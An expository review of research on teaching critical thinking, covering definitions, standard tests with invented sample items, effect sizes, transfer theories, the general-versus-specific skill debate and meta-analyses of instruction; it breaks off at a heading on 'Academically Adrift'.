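# Evidence on teaching critical thinking, argument mapping and philosophical reasoning

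## What critical thinking is and how its teaching is tested

Critical thinking is judging claims and arguments by their reasons and evidence. Two questions are whether teaching improves this skill and whether any improvement carries over to problems unlike those practised. A student who learns to analyse newspaper editorials, for example, might get better only at analysing editorials. Psychologists have debated this second question for more than a century, and educators have meanwhile made critical thinking a goal. In a 2011 survey cited in *Assessing Critical Thinking in Higher Education* (Liu, Frankel and Roohr, 2014), 95% of chief academic officers at 433 American institutions rated critical thinking among the most important intellectual skills for their students.

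AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their makers intend. People who train alignment researchers ask the question because part of the field, conceptual alignment work, rests mainly on arguments that are hard to check by experiment or proof. *Transfer Learning in Humans*, a literature review for a rationality-training project, identifies alignment as a new field where drawing out experts' knowledge looks especially important.

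### Skill and disposition

*Critical Thinking* (Facione, 1990), prepared for the American Philosophical Association, reports an influential definition from a panel of 46 experts, about half of them philosophers. Facione used the Delphi method, in which a director sends the panel written questions, circulates the answers anonymously, and asks again until opinions converge or it is clear that they won't. After nearly two years, the panel defined critical thinking as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" and listed six core skills: interpretation, analysis, evaluation, inference, explanation and self-regulation (checking and correcting one's own reasoning). Nearly all the panelists agreed on analysis, evaluation and inference, and about 87% agreed on the other three.

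The panel disagreed about whether critical thinking includes disposition, a person's readiness to use a thinking skill unprompted. For example, someone may be able to judge whether a piece of information is true but not do it (Center for Assessment, 2021). Of the panellists who gave an opinion, 61% held that traits such as open-mindedness and diligence are part of the meaning of "critical thinking", so a skilled but lazy reasoner is not a critical thinker. Another 30% used the term for the skills alone, so they would count a sophist who argues brilliantly for whatever pays as a critical thinker, though not a good one.

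The distinction between skill and disposition matters for teaching, even if the disagreement is partly about terminology. Dwyer (2023), in *An Evaluative Review of Barriers to Critical Thinking*, points out that a person can have either one without the other, and doubts that a short course can do much for motivation. A course might therefore raise students' exam scores without changing their habits.

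Halpern and Dunn (2021), in *Critical Thinking*, define critical thinking as the use of skills that make a desirable outcome more likely, and they include decision making and estimating likelihoods. Facione's Delphi panel treated decision making, problem solving and creative thinking as related to critical thinking but not part of it. Two researchers can therefore both report that a course "improved critical thinking" and mean different abilities. Researchers also dispute whether critical thinking is a single general skill.

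### The tests

Most of the evidence consists of scores on a handful of tests. The sample items below are invented, but each follows the format of its test.

The California Critical Thinking Skills Test grew out of the Delphi work and is entirely multiple choice. An item might read: "All the museum's night guards speak Welsh. Some Welsh speakers were born abroad. Does it follow that some of the night guards were born abroad?" The correct answer is no. Candidates get a total score and separate scores for analysis, evaluation, inference, deduction and induction. The separate scores are questionable because their reliability, or consistency, appears low. Liu and colleagues cite a study that put the internal consistency of these subscales between .21 and .51, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The subscale scores are therefore weak evidence that a course raised "inference" but not "analysis".

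In one section of the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, candidates rate a proposed inference on a five-point scale from true to false, with "insufficient data" in the middle. For example, a passage might say that a school offered free breakfasts and late arrivals fell that term. If the proposed inference is that pupils who ate the breakfasts also got better marks, the right answer is "insufficient data". Candidates get the point for recognising that data are missing, and don't have to work out what data they would need.

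Logical reasoning questions on the Law School Admission Test, which American law schools use to select students, look more like real arguments. In a short passage, someone might conclude that a town's new cycle lane got people cycling because it opened in May and bicycle sales there rose by a fifth in June. Candidates then pick the statement that most weakens the argument, in this case that sales rose just as much in nearby towns without a lane. They are scored only on recognising that comparison among five options, which is easier than thinking of it unaided.

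The psychologist Shane Frederick published the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions, in 2005. In a typical puzzle, a coat and a scarf cost 130 pounds together, the coat costs 100 pounds more than the scarf, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the scarf. The first answer that comes to mind is 30 pounds, but the correct answer is 15. People who don't check their first thought get it wrong, which makes the puzzle close to a test of disposition, though it also takes some arithmetic. It contains no argument to interpret or weigh.

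Essay tests require candidates to write their own answers. In the Ennis-Weir test, they evaluate a letter that contains flawed arguments. One paragraph of such a letter might claim that shops in the next town did better after a parking ban, so a ban would help here, and that anyone who objects must own a car. A good reply would say that the shops may have done better for other reasons, and that owning a car does not make an objection wrong. Essay tests are more realistic than multiple-choice tests, but their scoring is noisier. Liu and colleagues give a reliability of .43 for the hour-long written section of the Collegiate Learning Assessment, against .87 for the whole test, and most of that reliability comes from the short multiple-choice section. The Halpern test combines both formats. For each of 20 everyday scenarios, people first write a short answer and then choose among given ones.

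Researchers mostly measure dispositions by questionnaire. The California inventory has 75 statements to agree or disagree with, along the lines of "I look for the best case against my own view before I make up my mind." David Hitchcock, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Critical Thinking*, notes that anyone can see which answer earns the high score, and that even honest people may not know their own habits. He also reports that among almost 8,000 American students, scores on the inventory and on the California skills test correlated only weakly, and concludes that teachers cannot expect improvement in one to bring improvement in the other. The weak correlation shows that one score is a poor stand-in for the other, but a single round of testing cannot show whether teaching the skills would change the dispositions, or the reverse.

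A larger omission in all of these tests is that they give little or no credit for coming up with a new idea or noticing that an argument is about the wrong thing. Most give none, and the essay tests give a little. The test writers choose the questions, and in multiple-choice tests they also write the correct answers. The Delphi panel did list "conjecturing alternatives" as a sub-skill of inference, and Facione warned against narrowing the idea of critical thinking to what is easy to measure. Later researchers have not heeded this warning much. In *A Critical Analysis of Critical Thinking Interventions in Higher Education*, Schoute and Alexander (2025) reviewed 45 studies published between 2010 and 2023 and found that the measures often did not match the researchers' own definitions.

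Critical thinking can be tested carefully, at least when the test covers one narrow ability. Stephen Norris and Ruth King built a test of how well people judge which of two observation reports deserves more belief. They interviewed about 100 students about their answers and rewrote items until right answers generally came from good thinking and wrong ones from poor thinking. Few test-makers have comparable evidence for tests of "critical thinking" as a whole. As a more modest safeguard, Ennis recommends in *Investigating and Assessing Multiple-Choice Critical Thinking Tests* that people take a test themselves before relying on it, to see whether they accept the answer key.

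### Effect sizes and gain scores

Because the tests have different scales, researchers convert results into an effect size, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a score from the average):

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{taught}} - M_{\text{untaught}}}{SD}$$

Here *SD* is usually the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. Because *d* slightly overestimates the effect in small samples, the variant *g* multiplies it by about $1 - 3/(4N-9)$, where *N* is the total number of students. This correction lowers *d* by about 4% with 20 students and 0.4% with 200.

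Suppose taught students average 22.5 on a 40-question test, untaught students average 21, and the standard deviation is 5. The effect size is 1.5/5 = 0.30. If scores are normally distributed, the average taught student scores at about the 62nd percentile of the untaught group, rather than the 50th. If one student is picked at random from each group, the taught student scores higher about 58% of the time, so the gain is real but too small to notice by talking to two students.

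The effect size also depends on how spread out the scores are. At a selective college where scores are closer together, with a standard deviation of 3, the same difference of 1.5 questions gives an effect size of 0.50.

A gain score is often reported in the same units, but it measures how much one group's score rose between a test before the course and a test after it. Suppose both groups in the example began at 20. The untaught students rose to 21 because they had seen the test before, were a term older and were taking other courses. The taught students rose to 22.5, a gain of 0.50, of which the teaching accounts for 0.30. Suppose another study, with no comparison group, reports a gain of 0.30, from 20 to 21.5. If its students would have reached 21 without the course, the teaching added 0.10. A summary could list both results as 0.30, although the first course had three times the effect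 of the second.

Some researchers divide the gain by the standard deviation of the gains instead of the scores, which can inflate the effect size. If scores before and after correlate at 0.8, the effect size for the rise from 20 to 21.5 becomes 0.47 instead of 0.30, even though the students learned the same amount.

### Near and far transfer

Transfer is the application of something learned on one kind of problem to another kind. It is called near transfer if the two kinds are alike and far transfer if they are not. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, describes three steps: recognising that earlier knowledge applies, recalling it, and applying it to the new case. Students often fail at the first step because they do not see that material they know is relevant.

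Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, replaced the single scale from near to far transfer with nine dimensions. Six concern context: the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social setting, and the medium, such as writing or speech. The biology review gives the example of a student who learns some genetics in an introductory course and, over the winter break, discusses with a relative the chance that the relative's baby will have brown eyes. The knowledge is nearly the same, only months have passed, and she is still reasoning on her own. But the place has changed, the purpose is no longer coursework, and she is talking instead of answering exam questions. The other three dimensions concern what the learner carries over: whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle, whether the improvement is in speed, accuracy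 or approach, and whether she must remember and select the skill herself or only carry it out on request.

By these standards, an exam at the end of a critical thinking course tests near transfer in almost every respect, even if its topics are new. Students take it in their usual room, a week after the last class, and know which skills it requires. Barnett and Ceci concluded that a single effect size for far transfer makes no sense, because studies with that label may have changed quite different things between training and test.

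A weakness of the scheme is that a reviewer can assign the distances after seeing the results. The biology review classes an experiment in which students successfully applied knowledge of bat wings to aeroplane wings as relatively near transfer. It classes an experiment in which students failed to get from one idea to another within the same section of a textbook chapter as farther transfer. That ranking may be right, but few people would have chosen it beforehand. LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning*, still find little agreement on when skills generalise, partly because researchers mean different things by "context".

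Halpern and Dunn are more optimistic and hold that critical thinking skills do transfer "when taught for transfer". In practice this usually means that the teacher gives varied examples and points out what they have in common. This seems sensible, but it works partly because the later problem is then closer to something the student has already practised, so success is weaker evidence that students can handle problems no teacher foresaw.

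### What each design can rule out

Any rise in scores can have causes other than the teaching, and study designs differ in how many of these they rule out. Self-selection is the hardest to rule out, because people who choose philosophy or join a debating club may already have been reasoning better, or improving faster, than others before they were taught. The table lists the designs from weakest to strongest, although the first two are about equally weak and have opposite flaws.

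| Design | Rules out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two existing groups, tested once | Practice from taking the test twice | Self-selection |
| One group, tested before and after | Fixed differences between people | Practice, maturation, other courses |
| Quasi-experiment: taught and comparison groups, not formed by chance, tested before and after | Practice and maturation that both groups share; measured differences at the start | Keener students who would have improved faster anyway; a better teacher |
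| Randomised trial against ordinary lessons | Self-selection, apart from the luck of the draw | Extra time and attention; unequal dropout; coaching for the test |
| Randomised trial against an equally demanding course, with graders unaware of who took which | Extra time and attention; graders' hopes | Unequal dropout; coaching for the test; whether the gain lasts or transfers |

Statistical adjustment can reduce bias in the weaker designs, but only from traits that researchers measured. Randomised trials give less precise results when researchers assign whole schools instead of individual pupils, because pupils in the same school resemble each other. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between schools, 1,000 pupils in 20 schools of 50 provide about as much information as 170 pupils assigned individually. Even a flawless trial that uses a multiple-choice test is good evidence about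 scores on that kind of test, but not necessarily about critical thinking more broadly.

Pooling many studies gives a steadier average, but it cannot correct faults the studies share, and it is also vulnerable to publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. Suppose a type of course has a true effect of 0.10 and many teams test it with 50 students in each group. Chance alone will scatter their estimates by about 0.20 either way, and only estimates of about 0.40 or higher will pass the usual test of statistical significance. About 7% of the teams will get such a result. If journals publish only those results, the published studies will average nearly 0.50, about five times the true effect, even if every one is an honest randomised trial.

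## Whether reasoning is one general skill or many

If good reasoning is one skill, a student who learns in a logic class to spot bad inferences should also spot them in a history book or a medical leaflet. If it is many separate skills, the student will have to relearn much of it in each subject. Philosophers of education and psychologists disagree about which it is, and so about how to teach it.

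### The case for a general skill

Generalists, among them the philosophers Robert Ennis and Richard Paul, point out that some standards apply in every subject. Premises must be relevant to the conclusion, claims must be consistent with each other, and an explanation is weak if nobody has considered the alternatives. People in unrelated fields can therefore make the same mistake. An engineer might call a bridge safe because it passed a load test that every safe bridge must pass, and a historian might call a letter genuine because the paper is the right age. Both have treated a necessary condition as a sufficient one. Generalists conclude that teachers can teach such standards directly, apart from any particular subject. They accept that subjects differ in their language and in how they apply arguments, as Davies (2013) points out in defending the generalist view in *Critical thinking and the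 disciplines reconsidered*.

Shared standards of reasoning do not show that people have a general skill. Consistency matters in every subject, but someone who has learned to check for it in geometry may never think to check a political speech for it. Hitchcock, in the main Stanford Encyclopedia entry on critical thinking, reports Paul's complaint that piecemeal lessons in argument analysis can produce more skillful sophists, who find fault only with the views they already reject.

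### The case for separate skills

John McPeck, a Canadian philosopher of education, thought that teaching thinking as a separate subject was futile. "Thinking, by definition, is always thinking about something", he wrote in 1981, and that something is never everything in general. In *The Evaluation of Critical Thinking Programs*, he compares general reasoning ability to being "generally speedy". People can be fast at running, typing or changing mufflers, but nobody credits them with a single skill of speed. He adds that test-makers confuse achievements with abilities. Someone who reached a summit may have climbed or taken a helicopter. Similarly, recognising a hidden assumption might depend on knowledge of tax law in one case and of poetry in another, with no common ability behind the two.

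The argument that there is no general thinking skill because thinking is, by definition, always about something fails. Davies parodies it by observing that printing, too, is always printing something, and Paul and the philosopher Harvey Siegel pointed out that writing is always about some subject, yet teachers can teach general writing ability. These replies leave open whether thinking, like writing, can be taught as a general ability. The comparison with speed is a better argument, but it depends on empirical facts. If people who trained as sprinters also began to type faster, it would make sense to talk about general speed.

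McPeck denied that his dispute with Ennis was simply empirical, because they defined critical thinking differently and would not accept the same evidence. Yet he supported his view with psychologists' findings, including a 1982 review in which Jonathan Evans concluded that deductive reasoning depends heavily on content. He also exempted IQ from his doubts about general abilities. This is a large exemption because intelligence tests include reasoning problems, though a course may not be able to improve an ability even if it is general.

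Part of the confusion is that "subject-specific" can mean several things. Hitchcock distinguishes these claims:

- Conceptual specificity: general thinking abilities are impossible by definition. The ability to notice when someone has confused necessary and sufficient conditions is a counterexample.
- Epistemological specificity: the norms of good thinking vary between fields. This is partly true, since the rules for solving a differential equation are no help in deciding whether a painting is a Picasso. But many fields test a hypothesis by working out what it predicts and checking.
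- Empirical specificity: people who think well in one area do not necessarily think well in another.

Only the empirical claim bears directly on whether what students learn in a course will transfer, and nobody can establish it from definitions. Ennis saw value in the epistemological claim and in a claim about domains, but objected that all the versions rest on vague words such as "domain" and "field". Specificity leaves room for much more transfer if genetics and ecology count as one domain than if they count as two.

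Tim Moore, a researcher on higher education, interviewed roughly six academics in each of three disciplines about what being critical meant, and their answers illustrate how norms differ. A philosopher described checking whether someone's reasons support the conclusion, a historian described building a picture of the past from sources, and a literary scholar described asking why a play has value. Davies objects that these are the opinions of a few people, and that Moore presents a false choice, because a historian can check whether reasons support a conclusion and still need methods peculiar to history.

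### Recognising the problem

The psychologist Daniel Willingham makes a more modest case in *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (American Educator, 2020). He accepts that some principles hold everywhere, but thinks that transfer often fails at the first step, which is recognising that a principle applies. Most people would want more than two throws before deciding that dice are loaded, yet they will decide that a pupil is bad at maths after two poor tests. Both problems have the same deep structure, drawing a conclusion from a small sample, but they look unrelated.

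Recognising a problem's structure may still not be enough to solve it. Science students learn that a control group should match the experimental group in everything except the treatment. No experimenter can match people on every trait, so applying this general rule to a study of learning requires knowing which traits affect learning. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) similarly attributes much of experts' advantage to extensive knowledge, which affects what they notice.

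Willingham concludes that schools should teach critical thinking within each subject and plan on at least three to five years of practice for the skills they want to last. This is sensible advice, because he finds no proven way to teach general skills directly, but his case is weaker as evidence that general skills don't exist. The people in his example who misjudge the pupil already understand sample size but don't think of it. He says that after enough practice people see at once that sample size matters, whether the problem concerns cars or savings bonds. That sounds like a general skill that takes a long time to learn. He also grants that experts outside their own field still do better than novices.

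In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, a study of chess experts, players working on positions from their own area of specialisation performed about as well as players one standard deviation above them in general chess skill. This is a big advantage, but greater general skill at chess can also make up for missing specialist knowledge. All the problems came from chess, so the result doesn't show whether chess helps with anything else.

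### Doing the steps badly

Sharon Bailin, another philosopher of education, objects to the lists of skills themselves. *Common Misconceptions of Critical Thinking* (Bailin, Case and colleagues, 1999) rejects accounts of critical thinking as skills, mental processes or procedures, partly because a person can carry out any step on such a list uncritically. A student asked for three alternative explanations can write down three absurd ones. To do the task well, she has to know which alternatives deserve attention, and that usually takes knowledge of the subject.

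This is a good objection to a course that rewards students for completing steps, and to tests that score them the same way, but it doesn't show that the standards for doing a step well differ from subject to subject. One of Bailin's own cases even suggests the opposite. *The Problem With Percy* describes a student who writes a poor paper because he thinks that people give arguments and evidence only in philosophy or critical thinking courses. Bailin attributes this to his understanding of knowledge rather than his abilities or dispositions. But the idea Percy is missing, that claims in any subject need support, is a very general one.

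### Identical elements

People doubted general training long before McPeck. In the nineteenth century, many educators believed that Latin and geometry trained the mind for everything else. *The influence of improvement in one mental function* (Woodworth and Thorndike, 1901) tested a simple version of this idea on six people. In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. They improved with practice, but generally improved less on other shapes.

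Even the abilities to judge neighbouring sizes seemed partly separate. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for areas of 42. With ten guesses at each size, one such jump could easily be luck, but the experiments produced more large jumps than chance would explain. Woodworth and Thorndike concluded that practice at one task improves another only where the two share "identical elements". For example, someone who had learned the look of a 49-square-centimetre rectangle could compare a triangle with it. Someone who had noticed their tendency to guess too low could correct for it with any shape.

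Thorndike later compared high school students' test scores in autumn and spring, and found that those who took Latin had gained no extra advantage. This counts against Latin as general training, but the tasks in the 1901 experiments were very unlike argument, and nobody taught the six people a principle that they might have applied elsewhere. "I tend to guess low, so I should aim higher" could help with budgets and deadlines as well as triangles. If an identical element can be that abstract, the theory permits a lot of transfer, and if psychologists identify the elements only after seeing the results, the theory is compatible with any result.

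### General strategies and local knowledge

The education researchers David Perkins and Gavriel Salomon thought that each camp had oversimplified. Their paper *Are Cognitive Skills Context-Bound?* (1989) proposes that general and specialised knowledge work "in close partnership". *Cognitive Skills Help Fashion Adaptive Minds*, a summary by the psychologist Winston Sieck, illustrates their argument with the philosopher's habit of looking for counterexamples. The habit works on almost any topic, but finding a counterexample to a claim about immigration takes some knowledge of immigration. Experts solve routine problems mostly by recognising familiar patterns. When a problem is unusual, they turn to general strategies, such as solving a simpler version or asking what would happen if some quantity were zero or infinite.

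Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, describe two ways learning carries over to new situations. On the "low road", long and varied practice makes a response nearly automatic, and a similar situation triggers it. For example, a car driver can drive a small rented truck because the steering wheel and gear shift are familiar. On the "high road", a person deliberately works out a general principle and looks for other places to use it. A chess player new to politics might ask what it would mean to control the political centre. Low-road transfer is usually to similar situations, while high-road transfer can reach very different ones but takes effort. Perkins and Salomon think much ordinary teaching prepares students for neither.

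Perkins and Salomon support the point about practice with two studies of literacy. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai, a West African people who learned their own script outside school and used it for a narrow range of purposes. Vai who could read the script did no better on general cognitive tests than those who couldn't. Alexander Luria had found large effects of literacy and education in the Soviet Union, among people who used reading and writing in many ways. Perkins and Salomon infer that varied use made the difference. It may have, but Luria's readers had also received an education, which could explain the result on its own.

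A larger problem is that the theory can explain almost any result. If a course fails to transfer, a defender can say that the practice was too narrow or that the students didn't abstract the principle. A fair test has to specify in advance how much practice is enough. The chess example also shows only that someone can apply a chess principle to politics. Judging whether controlling the centre is good political advice requires knowledge of politics.

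### The same fallacy taught four ways

In 1989 Ennis distinguished four ways to teach critical thinking, and Bellevue College summarises them for its teachers. A course might, for example, teach the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which has the form "if A then B; B; therefore A". Someone commits this fallacy by arguing that if the king ordered a fire, he would have destroyed his letters from that month; the letters are missing; so he ordered it.

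In the *general* approach, students learn about the fallacy in a separate reasoning course. The teacher writes the pattern on the board, gives examples about illness, car trouble and the king, and has students practise identifying it.

With *infusion*, the lesson takes place in history class and the teacher makes the principle explicit. Students suggest other reasons the letters might be missing, such as damp or a careless archivist. The teacher then names the fallacy and asks the students where else they have seen it.

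*Immersion* leaves the principle unstated. The history students investigate the letters, find that the archive flooded twice, and drop the conclusion about the king. They have reasoned well without being told that the lesson was about reasoning.

A *mixed* course combines separate instruction with infusion or immersion. Students learn the pattern in the reasoning course and apply it to the king's letters in history class the same week.

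McPeck's view leads to immersion, since he wanted better teaching of the traditional disciplines instead of courses in informal logic. Ennis favours both a separate course and teaching within subjects. In Education Week (1986), the developer of one thinking-skills programme supported this on practical grounds, arguing that if schools rely on infusion alone, nobody is likely to coordinate the teaching across subjects, and students don't end up with an integrated set of skills.

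*Instructional effects on critical thinking* (2009) compared three of the methods directly. The researchers randomly assigned undergraduates, working in pairs, to general teaching, infusion, immersion or a control group, then gave each pair an ill-defined problem. After adjustment for earlier scores on the California skills test, the comparisons favoured infusion and immersion. This is some evidence for teaching within a subject, but performance on one problem can't show which method would help most with other problems.

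### What each account predicts

Most of these theorists did not make predictions about particular kinds of training, but their accounts imply some.

| Account | Logic course | Philosophy degree | On-the-job research training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general skill (Ennis, Paul) | Better reasoning about any topic the student knows enough about | Broad gains, since students practise argument for years | Gains that largely survive a change of field |
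| Separate skills (McPeck, Willingham) | Gains on problems like those in the course, and few elsewhere | Gains on philosophical questions and on topics the degree covered | Large gains in the field, most of them lost outside it |
| General strategies working through local knowledge (Perkins and Salomon) | Little transfer unless examples vary or students practise looking for new uses | More transfer than from one course, if students argue about varied subjects | Large gains in the field; gains elsewhere if the supervisor draws out the principles |

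McPeck's row needs a qualification. He thought that history, literature, philosophy and science inform everyday decisions, so he could expect studying philosophy to help a graduate reason better about euthanasia. He also rejected standardised tests as a measure of critical thinking, so he would not have treated their scores as evidence for or against his view. Bailin's objection suggests also checking whether students perform more of the steps they were taught but reach no better conclusions.

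Many results would fit all three accounts. Each predicts that logic students will do better on a logic exam, and that new researchers will improve at the work they do every day. Even a philosophy graduate's high score on the Law School Admission Test does little to show which account is right, because the test involves criticising short arguments, which is close to what philosophy students practise.

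A more informative test would use a subject in which people know the relevant facts but have not practised judging arguments. Trained and untrained people would judge a flawed argument, first without a hint and then after a reminder of the principle taught in the training. If the trained group does better without a hint, this supports the general skill account, though Perkins and Salomon would also expect this result after varied practice. If the trained group does better only after the reminder, the training taught a usable principle but not when to use it, which is the failure Willingham describes. If the trained group does no better even then, either the training taught little or what it taught does not work outside the subject used in training. Testing both groups in that original subject would show which.

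## What pooled studies of critical thinking instruction show

Researchers have tested hundreds of critical thinking courses, but seldom in careful stages. Most studies gave students an ordinary critical thinking test and compared average scores. Several teams have combined these results in meta-analyses, which average the effect sizes of many studies. For courses that set out to teach critical thinking, the average effect size is about 0.3, a small gain. Individual courses vary widely around that average, and nobody has explained why.

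### How researchers combine studies

A large study estimates an effect more precisely than a small one, so it should count for more. In the simplest method, a study's weight is $1/SE^2$, where *SE* is its standard error, roughly how far chance shifts a result. With 50 students in each group the standard error is about 0.20, and with 200 in each it is about 0.10, so the larger study counts four times as much.

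This makes sense if all the courses have the same true effect. If they don't, researchers usually add the variance of the true effects, $\tau^2$, to each study's own error:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{\sum w_i g_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{SE_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

If true effects vary between courses with a standard deviation of 0.4, then $\tau^2$ is 0.16 and the two weights are 5.0 and 5.9, so the larger study counts only slightly more than the smaller one. The drawback is that many small, weak studies can outweigh a few large, careful ones.

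Heterogeneity is variation between studies beyond what chance would produce. Researchers often report it as $I^2$, the estimated percentage of the observed variation that chance does not account for. If $I^2$ is near zero, an average effect of 0.3 means nearly every course helps a little. If it is 80%, some courses may help a lot while others have no effect or do harm, and the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one course.

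### Courses that set out to teach critical thinking

Philip Abrami and colleagues published the two best-known meta-analyses, both in the *Review of Educational Research*. In 2008 they pooled 161 effect sizes from 117 studies with 20,698 participants and found a mean effect of 0.341. Individual effects ranged from −1.0 to +2.75. Heterogeneity was high ($I^2$ above 90%), and Abrami's team acknowledged that this substantially weakened any claim that the mean was representative.

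The 2015 meta-analysis *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* collected 867 effect sizes from studies dating back to the 1930s. It excluded 15 extreme results, every study without a comparison group, and every result from a test of unknown quality. The remaining 341 effects, all on standardised tests, averaged *g* = 0.30, with an $I^2$ of 72%. In 80 of them, nearly a quarter, the taught students did worse than the comparison group.

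The breakdown below comes from Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023), a Technical University of Munich review for teachers, and its handout. The figures for study design include the weaker studies that Abrami's team later removed.

| Compared by | Group | Mean *g* | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | One group, before and after | 0.39 | 363 |
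| | Quasi-experiment | 0.33 | 361 |
| | Randomised experiment | 0.30 | 128 |
| Way of teaching | General (separate course) | 0.26 | 44 |
| | Infusion (in a subject, principles explicit) | 0.29 | 152 |
| | Immersion (in a subject, principles unstated) | 0.23 | 61 |
| | Mixed | 0.38 | 84 |
| Length | Up to two days | 0.66 | 13 |
| | Two days to a semester | 0.33 | 99 |
| | One semester | 0.27 | 130 |
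| | More than a semester | 0.23 | 96 |

Studies with weaker designs found slightly larger effects, as expected. Since randomised experiments still found an average effect of 0.30, self-selection cannot explain most of the gain. Extra attention or coaching for the test might explain some of it. Abrami's team found it hard to decide what counted as a comparison group, because some studies described theirs poorly and others gave theirs some critical thinking instruction too. Harapan, Setiawan and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier pooled work on inquiry-based learning for ignoring differences between comparison groups, in *Does Inquiry-Based Learning Improve Students’ Critical Thinking?*

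Abrami's team saw little sign of publication bias. They included dissertations, and they calculated how many missing studies with zero effect would bring the average down to a trivial 0.10. For the 2008 data, the number is 161 × (0.341 − 0.10)/0.10, or 388 studies. It seems unlikely that so many are missing, but the average could be badly inflated even if far fewer are. By the same arithmetic, adding about 80 such studies would cut the average by a third.

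Other methods estimate a corrected average. *Critical thinking skills of Chinese students*, a 2026 meta-analysis, used trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical studies until the results look symmetrical. This lowered its pooled figure from 0.462 to 0.371. That figure measures how well Chinese students score, not how much teaching helps them, so the size of the correction does not apply to Abrami's 0.30. Trim-and-fill can also overcorrect when results are lopsided for reasons other than missing studies.

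In their 2008 meta-analysis, Abrami's team concluded that mixed courses worked best and immersion worst, and urged teachers to make critical thinking an explicit aim. The 2015 results fall in a similar order, but the differences are no longer statistically significant, so they don't settle whether infusion or immersion works better. Mixed courses have the highest average, but that could be due to chance. The 2008 analysis reported a standard error of 0.01 for the overall mean, which is reasonable only if every study measured the same effect. For results this scattered, a standard error of about 0.05 is more realistic, and it makes small differences between ways of teaching much less certain.

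Effects were larger when the test covered critical thinking in the subject of the course, such as biology. These averaged 0.57 over 97 effects, or 0.40 on standardised tests alone. McPeck would have expected such a gap, but a test on the subject of the course is also closer to what students practised. In a chemistry study that Clearing House Unterricht describes, teachers trained twelfth-graders to classify and construct questions. The final test had students ask critical questions about topics such as a chocolate diet. The effects were very large, as would be expected when the test is so similar to the training.

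Giving the same students both a subject-specific and a general test of critical thinking is more informative. Schoute and Alexander describe a study by Tiruneh and colleagues (2016), who redesigned an introductory physics course and gave students a critical thinking test on electricity and magnetism as well as Halpern's general test. Students on the redesigned course outperformed the comparison group on the physics test but not on the general one.

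### Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring

Abrami's team also looked for features of successful courses. Coders read the description of each study and rated, from 0 to 3, how much it used dialogue, realistic problems (including case studies and role-play) and mentoring, meaning one-to-one work with someone more expert. The team then grouped studies by which of these methods were used more with the taught students than with the comparison students. Clearing House Unterricht reports average effects of 0.25 for realistic problems alone, 0.23 for dialogue alone, 0.32 for the two together and 0.57 for all three, though the last figure comes from only 19 effects.

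The data don't show that a teacher who adds mentoring to the other two will nearly double the gain, because nobody assigned mentoring to courses at random. A department that can afford one-to-one teaching may also have smaller classes or more enthusiastic staff. Instructor training is another likely explanation, since the 2008 meta-analysis found the largest effects in courses whose instructors had special training in teaching critical thinking. If courses with mentoring also tended to have trained instructors, the training could account for the 0.57 even if mentoring did nothing.

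This kind of comparison can mislead, as the results for course length show. Courses of up to two days averaged 0.66, and courses of more than a semester 0.23. This is more likely to be because short courses aim at a narrow skill and test it almost immediately than because less teaching works better. The differences by length were not statistically significant. The difference between 0.57 and 0.32 was, but only just. Abrami's team reported a probability of .024 from a one-sided test, or about .048 two-sided, and this was one of several comparisons they could have made.

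The ratings of the ingredients were also somewhat subjective. Coders agreed on about 80% of them, less than on anything else in the review. Abrami's team picked three courses to illustrate the combination, and the most successful was a high school history course with an effect of 1.13. By the team's own description, this course differed from its comparison course mainly in using realistic problems, with some extra discussion, so it is weak evidence for mentoring. An experiment could settle how much mentoring adds by using discussion and realistic problems in every class and adding mentoring in a randomly chosen half. The 0.57 is a good reason to run such an experiment, but it doesn't reliably predict the result. Later sections cover studies of mentoring itself and pooled comparisons of argument mapping with other courses.

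### Growth over a college career

Students may also become better thinkers without taking a course on thinking. In *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?*, Huber and Kuncel (2016) pooled 71 research reports spanning 48 years to estimate how much students improve over a normal college career. Critical thinking skills and dispositions both rose substantially. According to the American Educational Research Association's *Study Snapshot*, a summary of the paper, four years of college would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 72nd, which corresponds to an effect size of about 0.58.

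Huber and Kuncel's figure is almost twice Abrami's 0.30, but it is a gain score, which includes four years of maturation, while Abrami's average compares taught students with others. Few studies have followed young people who didn't go to college. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) describes one by Pascarella, who compared 30 college students with 17 similar people outside college for a year. Both groups improved, but the college students improved more, by an effect size of 0.44. In a simple comparison of groups that small, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 1.0, so the study hardly narrows down how much of the growth is due to college.

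Gains also seem to have shrunk over the decades. Earlier reviewers cited by Slate Star Codex estimated that final-year students were one standard deviation ahead of first-years in the 1980s and half a standard deviation ahead in the 1990s. Huber and Kuncel also found a decline, but did not take it as proof that colleges had become worse. Students may now arrive with more of these skills and have less to gain, or colleges may admit more students who are not ready to learn them.

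Huber and Kuncel found that nursing students gained no more in critical thinking than other students, even though nursing programmes are required to develop it. They concluded that stressing critical thinking throughout a curriculum does not necessarily add anything in the long run, and Huber pointed out that it takes time from reading, writing and mathematics.

This result and Abrami's 0.30 could both be right, although they seem to conflict. A course might raise scores by the end of term while other students catch up over the next three years. Many programmes may also announce critical thinking as an aim but change little in the classroom. In 2008, Abrami's team found the smallest effects where critical thinking was only listed among the course objectives. Students were also not randomly assigned to nursing, so nursing students might have gained less than others without the extra emphasis.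 Still, most course evaluations end with the course, so the nursing result deserves serious attention from anyone who wants lasting improvement.

### The dispute over *Academically Adrift*

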